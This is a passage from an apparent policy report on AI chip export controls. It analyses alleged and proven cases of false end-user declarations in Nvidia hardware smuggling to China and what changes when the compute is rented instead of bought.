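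BIS reached a parallel civil settlement. The corporate penalty was $140 million. Morgan Lewis calls the settlement the first to rest on an exporter's "reason to know, including an awareness of a high probability". A signed end-user statement in the name of Central South CAD Center would not have helped Cadence, because the company's own employees could have contradicted the statement. Cadence might have discovered the alias by comparing addresses with those of listed parties, as BIS now recommends, or by asking its sales staff in China who the customer really was.

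The evidence in this case was unusually explicit because a manager had explained in an email how to refer to a forbidden customer. BIS has a harder case when a company had warning signs but nobody wrote down what those signs meant.

### Nvidia and Megaspeed

The dispute over Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed is closer to that harder case. Megaspeed reportedly acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 onwards. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating whether some had gone to China. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sales list the next month, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). In the same month, US officials checked Megaspeed in person with Singaporean law enforcement, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

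The case has since become a criminal investigation led by the Justice Department, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the authorities have not established that anyone violated export controls.

Much of the criticism concerns the quality of Nvidia's checks. In October 2026 Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, reported that US officials had highlighted gaps in the company's due diligence. Bloomberg found more specific problems, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, summarizes:

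- Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, and the count was 50,000 too low.
- Nvidia told the government that it had visited eight data center operators. Two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.
- Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments.

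These findings would not by themselves prove that chips went to China. Nvidia said in November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be, and a month later that it had checked further warehouses holding the missing hardware. But an inventory check is unreliable if the seller starts with the wrong total. An auditor who looks for 86,000 chips and finds them all will report that none are missing, even if the customer received 136,000. The late imports also suggest that the effectiveness of a manufacturer's ban depends on its control over the partners who sell servers containing its chips.

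Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, but said the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written statement, he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it "believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". The EAR's standard is broader than what a company believed. If investigators found that employees had seen serious warning signs about a customer and not pursued them, executives' sincere belief that the customer was honest might not be a sufficient defence. No authority has made such a finding about Nvidia.

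Citing a separate smuggling case, the letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website argues that if Nvidia could not detect customers in Southeast Asia who were allegedly diverting chips to China, it very likely cannot monitor the end use of chips shipped directly to China. This is plausible, although a license for a direct sale can impose conditions that the seller would not otherwise have. Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee on national security and export controls. Huang argued that no company can stop smuggling alone.

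How authorities have treated sellers so far gives providers only partial guidance. The Cadence plea confirms that authorities will punish a company for ignoring what its employees know. The Nvidia dispute has not yet established how thorough a seller's checks must be when its employees only have grounds for suspicion.

### Cost and confidentiality

Providers object that they are not equipped to investigate their customers. The law firm Morgan Lewis writes that data centers are "not the police, nor are they even financial institutions", and expects many of their judgments about risk to be wrong. Another law firm, Hughes Hubbard (2025), predicted that chip suppliers would question foreign data centers even without actual knowledge of a problem, in case US authorities later decided that the facts had shown a high probability of one. This could lead to endless questions about harmless customers.

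Checking in stages would reduce the cost. If a thorough investigation costs $10,000, investigating only the 37 flagged customers in the earlier example would cost $370,000 instead of $10 million for all 1,000. Morgan Lewis recommends a written "high probability" protocol, so that staff apply the same criteria to every customer and can later show why they accepted or rejected an explanation. Such a record would make an accusation of self-blinding harder to sustain, though it would not be a safe harbor.

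Heim and colleagues expected the overall burden to be small because their proposals covered only customers with workloads costing tens of millions of dollars or more. The November 2026 rule weakens that argument. Its threshold corresponds to a rental of roughly $3 million over three months, so providers must ask many more customers about their owners.

The confidentiality objection is strongest when the provider also develops AI models. Several of the largest providers do, or have close partnerships with companies that do. A start-up that declares the size of its next model, its start date and its clients would give a competitor useful information. The provider could restrict the declaration to a separate compliance team, or let an independent auditor hold the sensitive parts and confirm only that they match the usage records. Neither requires the provider to read code. The objection is much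 weaker for questions about owners, payers and authorized users, because the answers reveal little about how a model works. These questions are also the most likely to expose a front company.

Heim and colleagues warn that strict checks in one country could drive customers to providers elsewhere. US export controls partly limit this because they also apply to American chips in foreign data centers. But a foreign provider that asks no questions can still win customers from a careful one, at least until its chip supplier or BIS notices.

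## False end-user statements in the AI chip smuggling cases

The fullest public record of false declarations comes from criminal cases about AI chips. Since August 2025, prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have announced at least seven cases in which they allege that someone gave a false user or destination to get Nvidia hardware for China. The people involved bought chips and servers instead of renting them, but they gave sellers much the same statements a compute provider might collect from a tenant.

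Most of the accusations remain unproved. A complaint or indictment contains what prosecutors believe they can prove, and the defendant may still win at trial. A guilty plea is much stronger evidence, but only against the person who enters it.

### Super Micro and the dummy servers

The biggest case by value concerns Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". They have not charged Super Micro.

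In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the US Department of Justice alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for that company's own use. After Super Micro delivered the servers, a logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly prepared false records that presented the buyer as the end user, to deceive Super Micro's compliance staff into approving the orders. One of the defendants was a member of Super Micro's board.

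The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of these went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

Super Micro's compliance team audited the buyer in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors say the real machines had already left for China and that the defendants had filled the storage sites with "dummy" servers, or non-working replicas. Prosecutors also say that one of the company's auditors was being entertained elsewhere at the buyer's expense when he should have been on site for an inspection, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*.

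The Commerce Department then arranged its own inspection. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies for it, loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the dummies. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing this. EconoTimes reports that the recording was made on 18 December 2025, the day before the inspection, and that Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

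An inspector who only compares stickers with a list of serial numbers will approve a dummy that carries the right sticker. An inspector could have exposed the replicas by picking a few machines and having them switched on, but the servers were supposedly in storage, which gave the buyer an excuse for not running them. If each server drew as much power as an eight-chip H100 server, running all 2,107 would have taken more than 21 megawatts, and a seller could reasonably have asked where the buyer planned to get that power.

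Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four conspiracy counts: violating export controls, smuggling goods, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. Obstruction was not among the original charges. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and Chang remains at large. Sun's plea does not establish that either of them took part.

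### Two signed certifications for Thai companies

The clearest example of signed forms is a Georgia case against Tommy Shad English, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng. The case is also unusual because neither order went through. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* gives the prosecutors' version of events.

In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian hardware company, supposedly for a company in Thailand. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a license for export to China. He signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not destined for China or any other country under heightened controls. This statement was enough for the deal to proceed to payment, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

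The deal began to fail when English, in an email about a forthcoming compliance review, asked the seller to copy in Zheng and Kelly. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was based in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was among the recipients. In February the chip manufacturer tried to verify the end user in Thailand and could not. The sale was never completed.

English went back to the same seller in April and asked for 500 servers on behalf of another Thai company. He signed an End User Certification naming that company as the end user, but this order failed too. A seller that keeps its old forms could easily see that the same American had signed for two different Thai companies within about six months. The first company had already proved impossible to verify.

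Investigators later obtained text messages that the seller could not have seen. In June 2023 Kelly told the others that someone needed more details about the company, its customers and its revenue. "I fake these weeks ago," English replied. The following March, Kelly mentioned customers in China in a draft message to recruit business partners, and Zheng told him to take China out. When Kelly said he had already told other people, Zheng answered that "no one can hold it as evidence" against them.

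Prosecutors filed complaints against all three men on 20 March 2026. The accusations remain unproved, but the part about the failed orders depends on fairly simple facts: who signed the form, what it stated and whether the Thai companies were real customers.

### Buyers inside the United States

A buyer can avoid questions about a foreign end user by claiming that the chips will stay in America. A sale from one American company to another normally needs no export license, so the seller submits no application to BIS and may have no foreign address to check.

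In the case of Hao Global, a company near Houston, the buying side told a seller's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, were exporting the chips or arranging for others to do so. Both pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Court documents unsealed that December describe exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and others falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them.

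Investigators traced more than $50 million in payments to Hsu and Hao Global that originated in China. The seller's compliance staff might not have seen these payments, because an American customer paid the seller. To learn of them, the staff would have had to ask how that customer was financing the purchase.

Other people were charged in related cases in Houston, and not all of them have admitted the charges. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors allege that workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings on chips with labels for "SANDKYAN", a company that does not exist. The false end-user statement was used to get the chips from the seller, and the false description of the goods was then meant to get them past customs.

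The US Department of Justice alleges that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used their company in Tampa, Florida, Janford Realtor, as a front to buy Nvidia chips and export them through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, the company allegedly never took part in a property transaction. Two shipments allegedly took 400 A100 chips to China. Prosecutors say law enforcement stopped two more, which included servers with H100s and 50 separate H200s.

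An estate agency's order for hundreds of AI chips should concern any seller, but prosecutors say one supplier in this case was part of the plan. In November 2025, they indicted Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama, along with Ho, Li and a fourth man, Jing Chen. A supplier that knows where the chips are going needs a declaration only for its records.

### Shipments through Singapore and Malaysia

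In two Los Angeles cases, American companies openly exported hardware but allegedly gave false destinations. For most of this period, advanced chips needed a license for China but not for Singapore or Malaysia. EconoTimes reports that in one of the cases, the papers appeared valid when the goods left the United States because the listed destinations did not require licenses.

Prosecutors filed the earlier case in August 2025 against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran ALX Solutions. The US Department of Justice says the company was founded shortly after the licensing requirement began and sent at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. A freight forwarder moves other people's goods and is hardly ever the end user, so a seller or customs officer who sees one listed as the final recipient can infer that the end user's name is probably missing.

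ALX reportedly received no money from the companies it was supposedly exporting to. Companies in China and Hong Kong reportedly paid it instead, with one transferring $1 million. According to the complaint, a US export control officer in Singapore tried to confirm one declared delivery and found that the customer did not exist at the address given. The charges against Geng and Yang are allegations.

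The other Los Angeles case is more recent and much larger. On 1 October 2026 the FBI arrested Greg Lui, whose company, Earthmade Computer, is in the suburb City of Industry. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the US Department of Justice accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. The purchases took place in 2023 and 2024, and the goods travelled through Malaysia and Singapore, according to IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026). Lui faces three counts, including one of conspiring to launder money.

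About two years passed between the last alleged purchase and the arrest. Even if prosecutors prove every allegation, Lui's customers will have had the servers for much of their useful life.

### A data center in Taiwan

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese company, had bought the servers from Super Micro, supposedly to install them in a data center in Taiwan.

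The sale faced stricter checks than most. The buyer had to be on a list of approved customers and could not resell the servers. Company staff had to visit the site for purchases of more than eight servers, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

Prosecutors say the defendants knew that the data center, owned by the telecommunications company Chief Telecom, did not have the power or network capacity for 130 servers, and kept the visit from revealing this. A senior manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch then emailed more senior staff that the check was complete and asked them to approve the order, according to 王 (2026), in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*. The manager allegedly also concealed that Flying Tiger was short of money and that the payments came from Chinese companies.

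The defendants also allegedly faked the appearance of a working data center and invented a lease, according to 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億*. 三立新聞網's *盜賣晶片藏鏡人／輝達美超微台灣高層涉盜賣 中國3藏鏡人身分曝光* reports that they planned to host the servers in Taiwan as a cover, replace them with low-end machines and send the real ones abroad when they had the chance.

An honest visitor could probably have found the problem in an afternoon by comparing the building's power supply with the power the servers needed. At around 14 kilowatts each, 130 servers would draw about 1.8 megawatts, not counting cooling.

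Prosecutors say 74 servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. They put the illegal gains at about $21.2 million, or roughly $287,000 per server, so the group could easily afford to buy silence. A Super Micro manager allegedly worked out where the servers were going and hinted as much to a colleague involved in the deal, who agreed to give him a share.

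Taiwanese customs noticed irregularities and intercepted the remaining 56 servers before they left, according to 何 (2026), in *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人*. Investigators had been looking into drug smuggling and came across the servers by accident.

Prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for four defendants, including the Nvidia manager, and leniency for two others, who confessed. Flying Tiger's actual head is a fugitive. In September Taiwan's over-the-counter stock exchange fined Albatron, a listed distributor whose executives are among the accused, NT$1 million (about $31,000, less than the alleged profit on a single server). The fine was for serious weaknesses in the company's controls over sales and purchasing, according to 三立新聞網's *違法轉運高階伺服器至中國！青雲高層遭聲押 櫃買祭百萬重罰*.

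### What the cases have in common

The table lists the main steps in each case. Where it gives no plea or confession, the third column contains only allegations.

| Case | What the buying side declared | What prosecutors say was true | What exposed or contradicted it | Legal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Executives of a Southeast Asian company, with insiders' help: the company is the end user | Servers went on to China | Camera footage, messages | Sun pleaded guilty (October 2026); Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is at large |
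| English, Kelly and Zheng | English, in two signed certifications: the servers are for Thai companies | The servers were for China | Names on an email, failed check in Thailand, messages | Complaints against three people (March 2026) |
| Hao Global | The buying side: the user is in the United States | Chips went to China and Hong Kong | Payments from China | Hsu and the company pleaded guilty (October 2025) |
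| Janford Realtor | The company's owners: a Florida company is the buyer | The company was a front, and 400 chips went to China | No property business; law enforcement stopped later shipments | Indictment of four people (November 2025) |
| ALX Solutions | The company: the goods are for Singapore and Malaysia | The goods were for China | Export and payment records, a check in Singapore | Complaint against two people (August 2025) |
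| Lui | Earthmade's papers: the goods are for third countries | Servers went to China | FBI investigation | Arrest and indictment (October 2026) |
| Flying Tiger | The company, with insiders' help: the servers will stay in a Taiwanese data center | 74 of 130 servers went to China | Drug investigation, customs | Nine people charged (August 2026); two confessed |

In every case the declaration named someone who could plausibly buy the hardware, or at least someone in a country where buying it was lawful. The people making the declarations only had to name the intermediary and leave out the Chinese customer, so they didn't need to forge that customer's identity. A form that asks for the "purchaser" and treats the answer as the end user makes this very easy.

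Payment records contradicted the declarations more consistently than any other evidence. In the Hao Global, ALX and Flying Tiger cases, investigators found payments from China for goods that were supposedly for someone else, and prosecutors say the Janford group also received wire transfers from China. The seller usually sees only the last payment, which comes from an intermediary with an ordinary bank account. To find the earlier payments, it would have to ask a new customer for bank statements or a financing agreement, as a mortgage lender would. This seems reasonable for an order worth tens of millions of dollars.

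In the Super Micro and Flying Tiger cases, people inside the companies that sold or approved the hardware allegedly helped produce the false assurances, which made some of the checks worthless. These insiders knew what reviewers would ask for, and their colleagues had reason to trust them. Insiders also make a longer form less useful, because they can coach the customer on every additional question.

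English and his associates had no such help, as far as prosecutors have alleged. The chip manufacturer also tried to find the Thai customer itself instead of accepting what the server company had collected. In Taiwan, the manager who reported that the site check was complete had allegedly joined the scheme. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest giving the final check to someone who earns nothing from the sale and is not chosen by the sales team.

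The two Thai certifications are the best evidence that a declaration can help stop a sale. Neither signature revealed anything by itself, but English's forms named companies in a particular country as the users, which the manufacturer could verify.

### Government end-use checks

The US government also visits foreign buyers. In an end-use check, an official tries to confirm that the declared user is genuine and that the goods are, or will be, at the declared location. BIS does some checks before it approves a license and others after delivery. It records an unfavorable result when the official cannot confirm these facts, which can happen because the statement was false or because the company moved, closed or refused to cooperate.

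BIS officials reported more than 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal year 2023, then a record. These checks covered every kind of controlled product, and AI chips are only a small part of that. BIS does far fewer checks in China, where the government has to agree to each visit. Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee reported in December 2023 that BIS averaged 55 checks a year there between 2016 and 2021, against about 4,000 licenses a year, or roughly one check for every 73 licenses.

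Unfavorable results are common where the government publishes them. The State Department runs a similar program for arms exports, called Blue Lantern, and in many years it has classed around a fifth or more of the checks it closed as unfavorable. The program deliberately targets suspicious-looking transactions, so the share would probably be much lower in a random sample of arms buyers.

Since October 2022, if a foreign government prevents an end-use check for 60 days, BIS can begin to put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to that company harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. This policy can hurt an honest company whose government refuses checks, but without it, a government could protect companies that make false statements by refusing to schedule visits.

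In early 2025 BIS had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia, the region through which prosecutors say most of the hardware in the American cases passed. An officer who made four visits a week would complete about 200 a year, spread across every controlled product and every country in the region. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, contrasts the value of the smuggled chips with the much smaller budget of the agency that polices them.

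The Super Micro case shows why the number of completed visits can also mislead. Prosecutors say the defendants prepared their dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. If an inspector mistakes dummies for real equipment, the visit counts as a favorable result. More visits of the same quality would catch buyers with an empty warehouse but might miss those who fill it with dummies.

### Why the cases do not give a rate of false statements

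These cases include only lies that somebody discovered and that prosecutors thought they could prove. They leave out honest statements, which nobody has counted, so the cases don't show that end-user statements in the chip trade are usually false.

Suppose sellers receive 10,000 end-user statements for advanced chips, a number invented for this example, and seven are found to be false. If investigators discover half of all false statements, there were 14, or 0.14 percent of the total. If they discover one in a hundred, there were 700, or 7 percent. The seven known cases are consistent with both rates.

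In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Even an exact count of smuggled chips would not show how many end-user statements were false, because one statement can cover thousands of chips, as in the Super Micro case, and a buyer who signed honestly may later resell to a smuggler.

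Prosecuted cases also give a skewed picture of how false statements are discovered. Messages, payments and customs checks feature in these cases much more often than suspicious forms. But when a form makes a seller suspicious, the seller usually refuses the order. The customer goes elsewhere, no chips leave the country and prosecutors may never hear about it. Sellers may have turned away hundreds of buyers this way or almost none. The English case includes two failed orders because investigators had messages linking them to a wider plan.

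For the same reason, the people in these cases may be less careful than smugglers in general. Investigators can more easily build a case against someone who discusses forged company documents in a group chat or swaps serial numbers in front of a camera. Prosecutors also have reasons to prefer large cases and defendants they can arrest, so a smuggler who buys 50 chips at a time and never visits the United States is less likely to appear in the record.

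A random audit would give a better estimate. If BIS chose 300 statements at random, investigated each thoroughly and found no false ones, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of all statements were false, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5 percent. If its investigators recognised only half of the false statements they examined, the limit would be about 2 percent. BIS would have to visit many buyers who gave no cause for concern, which is hard to justify while it cannot make enough visits to suspicious buyers.

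## What changes when the compute is rented

The smugglers in the hardware cases had to get heavy servers past sellers, freight companies and customs officers. A company that lies to rent compute doesn't have to buy or ship any chips, so it has fewer people to deceive. But it gets only temporary access, which the provider can withdraw.

### Controls that a chip seller does not have

Heim and Egan concluded in 2023 that governments can control compute rentals more precisely than chip sales. Once a chip has been exported, they argued, the exporting country has no way to monitor or stop its use, although it can still punish violations it discovers. A compute provider can keep checking who its customer is, measure how much compute the customer uses and cut off access at any time.

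In a rental, the chips stay in the provider's building. A tenant can't repack them for shipment or put their serial numbers on dummies, as the defendants allegedly did in the Super Micro case. The provider can count the machines without asking the tenant. This is no protection against a dishonest provider, which bought the chips and can ship them elsewhere.

A provider that can cut off access can limit how much computing a customer gains by lying. Suppose the Lisbon company rents 4,000 H100s for eight weeks, and the provider discovers after three weeks that the declaration was false and ends the rental. The customer will have received about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 7.7 × 10²⁴. A smuggler whose lie is discovered after three weeks may already have all the chips in China, where they could run for another four years and do 26 times as much computing as they would in an eight-week rental.

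The provider has a reason to hesitate, though, because at $2 per chip-hour it would lose about $6.7 million in revenue over the remaining five weeks. It would also need a contract that allows it to end a rental over a false declaration, preferably without first having to prove the lie in court. Even then, the customer may keep what it has already trained. Developers save copies of a model at regular intervals during a run, so a customer cut off in the third week could continue from the latest copy at another provider.

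The provider can also ask for a new declaration during the run. If each check had a 20 percent chance of exposing a false answer and the checks were independent, four checks would have a 59 percent chance of exposing it. In practice, the checks will often fail for the same reason. For example, a hidden parent company missing from a register in January will probably still be missing in February.

### Why a rental can be easier to lie about

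When a foreign customer logs in to rented compute, no goods cross a border, so there are no shipping papers to contradict the declaration and nothing for customs officers to inspect. Customs stopped 56 of the 130 servers in the Taiwanese case, but no equivalent official would see a foreign customer's training run on rented servers.

Governments also depend on the country that hosts the data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in the November 2026 rule that the Commerce Department will monitor which countries tolerate evasion. The department may respond with measures such as import restrictions or new license requirements for chips.

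A customer can pass on access by sharing login credentials, or resell part of its rental under a contract that the provider never sees. It can also use several subsidiaries to rent from several providers. Heim and Egan call this "structuring" and suggest that providers share information about customers approaching a threshold. Providers could protect confidentiality by using private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the names on both their customer lists without revealing the others.

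Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s from each of two providers. Private set intersection would find the match if the company gave both providers the same name or parent, but not if a different subsidiary signed each contract and both concealed the parent. The company might not need to lie, because the November 2026 rule counts computing power in a single data center or in linked ones, so two unlinked data centers with 500 H100s each would both be below the threshold of roughly 760. Splitting one large training run between them would be slow and awkward, but the company could easily run separate smaller jobs.

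A dishonest tenant can also finish its work before the government acts. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not add it to the Entity List until November 2026. In that time, a tenant could have completed at least a dozen eight-week training runs in sequence and copied out each model within minutes of finishing it. By then, the provider would have had no access left to cut off.

A provider could delay the copying of model weights by holding large outgoing transfers until the customer signs its final declaration. This would be intrusive, since customers have ordinary reasons to move large files, and a determined customer could evade the hold by sending the weights in small pieces. But for the largest rentals, a hold of a few days might give the provider its last chance to act on a suspicion.

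### INF Tech and the chips in Jakarta

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, seems to be the best-documented case of a Chinese company renting restricted chips. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced how the company got access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia was not allowed to sell to China.

According to PC Gamer's summary of the newspaper's report, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server manufacturer in Silicon Valley, which sold 32 racks of servers to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. Indosat reportedly bought them after securing INF Tech as a customer, so at least one company in the chain knew from the start who would use the machines.

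According to Tom's Hardware, a company in Jakarta operated the chips and INF Tech had access to them, an arrangement that lawyers considered completely legal. PC Gamer described the chips as having made their way to China. The deal's legality depended on whether the chips were shipped to Shanghai or a Shanghai company only logged in to them. Exporters already needed a license to supply such chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad, but Indosat was an Indonesian buyer, and the requirement did not cover its tenants.

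PC Gamer reports that the seller, Aivres, has a parent company one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. That stake would be too small to trigger BIS's rule on companies at least half owned by listed parties, even if the rule were not suspended.

No declaration by INF Tech about how it would use the chips appears to be public. It had little reason to hide its nationality, since the rental was lawful even for a Chinese customer. Its purpose could have mattered legally only if a supplier knew that the chips would train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Nothing in these accounts suggests that INF Tech was training such models, but an outsider could not have ruled it out from the start-up's description of its business.

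The same deal would now need a license. A chip of this type has a TPP of about 40,000, so 2,300 of them total around 92 million, more than seven times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Five of the 32 racks would exceed it. If Indosat was still renting the machines to INF Tech when the rule took effect, it has until 17 February 2027 to get a license to continue. Models for finance and health don't obviously qualify for the exemption for recommender systems.

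### Two questions about Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asian data centers, including some in Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Authorities also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The rentals could have been lawful before November 2026, but shipping the chips to China without a license would have been a violation. News coverage often treats the two as one case.

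ABC News reports that the Singaporean government investigated Megaspeed over "potential false declarations" about servers that were exported through Singapore to Malaysia and may later have gone elsewhere. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Its statements about the servers' location were false if the servers went on to China, but true if they stayed in Malaysia, no matter who logged in to them. Knowing where the servers went would not show whether Megaspeed's Chinese customers told it the truth about what they were training.

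An inspector who finds every chip in Malaysia has therefore established only whether the chips were diverted. To learn who used them, the inspector would need Megaspeed's customer contracts and access logs. Nvidia's disputed inventory checks could not have shown who used the chips, even if their count was correct.

The case also shows that a government may be slow to act on a suspicion for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. ABC News reports that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) describes divisions within the administration. A provider that cuts off a customer only after the government blacklists it may act long after the customer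 has finished its work.

### Why there is little evidence about lying tenants

Before November 2026, Chinese companies could often legally rent chips that they were not allowed to buy, so they did not need to lie for many of these rentals. In 2023, Heim and Egan recommended that BIS change its rules to stop American providers from renting large amounts of compute to companies on the Entity List.

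There seems to be no public prosecution of a rental customer for falsely declaring what it would train. This does not show that rental customers are more honest than chip buyers, because for most of the period the smuggling cases cover, a Chinese customer could rent the same machines under its real name.

Some customers had reasons to be discreet anyway. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held data for training a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. Their employer had previously rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, but after checks in Singapore became stricter, the Malaysian data center asked it to use a company registered in Malaysia. A contract with a local company hides the Chinese parent from anyone who doesn't ask about owners, even though it isn't a false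 statement.

A data center provider could also have a stronger motive to lie than its tenant. A provider with a Chinese tenant might have feared losing its chip supply if it refused to sign the attestation BIS recommended in May 2025, even though the tenant had done nothing unlawful and had told the provider everything.

The November 2026 rule gives many more tenants a reason to lie. A Chinese company that wants 2,000 chips for a language model can now get them more easily if the provider believes the company belongs to someone else. The rule has been in force for only about two weeks, so it is too early to know how many will try to lie.

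Older records may help to catch tenants who hide a Chinese parent company. Before the rule, many Chinese tenants presumably named their real parent because they had little reason to hide it, so providers have their names, payment details and usage patterns from that time. If a Chinese customer closes a 2,000-chip account in February and a new company in Singapore opens one of the same size a week later, the provider can compare the two accounts' payers, staff accounts and software settings. An unrelated customer might rent the same number of chips, but it is unlikely to have the same engineers logging in.

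### How one false answer passes up the chain

A chip exporter usually learns about the final user through a chain of declarations, from the end customer to a reseller, from the reseller to a data center, and from the data center to the exporter. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China formalises one part of this chain, since the exporter relies on the receiving company to screen its remote users.

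Suppose the robotics laboratory wants 4,000 H100s, and the Lisbon company agrees to rent them from a data center in Finland and resell the access. The data center orders new chips to fill the contract. A manufacturer in Shenzhen secretly owns the laboratory through a holding company, and the laboratory's director knows this.

| Who makes the statement | To whom | What it says | What the signer believes |
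|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics laboratory | Lisbon company | We have no parent company in a D:5 country or Macau | Knows it is false |
| Lisbon company | Data center | Our end user has no such parent | Thinks it is true |
| Data center | Chip exporter | These chips will not provide significant computing power to such companies | Thinks it is true |
| Chip exporter | Its own compliance file | This shipment does not need a license under § 744.24 | Thinks it is true |

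The first three statements are false, but only the laboratory lied. The rental is well above the threshold, and the resale does not exempt it because the rule covers "direct or indirect access". The exporter's license requirement depends on what it knows, so if it had no warning signs, it may have been right that it did not need a license, even though the shipment gives a Chinese company the access that the rule is meant to restrict.

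The three signed forms all depend on the laboratory's word, so they shouldn't be counted as three separate pieces of evidence. If the Lisbon company, the data center and the exporter each investigated independently, and each had a 50 percent chance of discovering the Shenzhen owner, the lie would get past all three only one time in eight. If only the Lisbon company investigated and the others accepted its form, it would go undetected half the time.

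Details also get lost as the declaration passes up to the exporter. The laboratory might describe a model for controlling warehouse robots, which the Lisbon company shortens to "commercial AI development" and the data center then reduces to "IaaS". Someone at the exporter who knows the robotics industry might have recognised the laboratory's name as part of the Shenzhen group, but the name never reaches them.

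The data center could avoid some of this by requiring the laboratory to sign a declaration addressed to the data center and attaching the declaration to its own statement to the exporter. The laboratory's answers would then reach the company that has the usage records and can cut off access. Resellers may object that a data center could use their customers' names to poach them. The contract could forbid this, or an independent auditor could hold the names and check the owners.

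Resellers also have to pass corrections up the chain. If the Lisbon company discovers the Shenzhen owner in the third week, the data center can stop the run only if the Lisbon company tells it. By reporting the problem, the Lisbon company would lose its income from the resale and might still owe the data center for five unused weeks. Resellers would be more likely to report a false declaration promptly if their contracts released them from the remaining payments for doing so.

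## Offences and penalties for a false declaration

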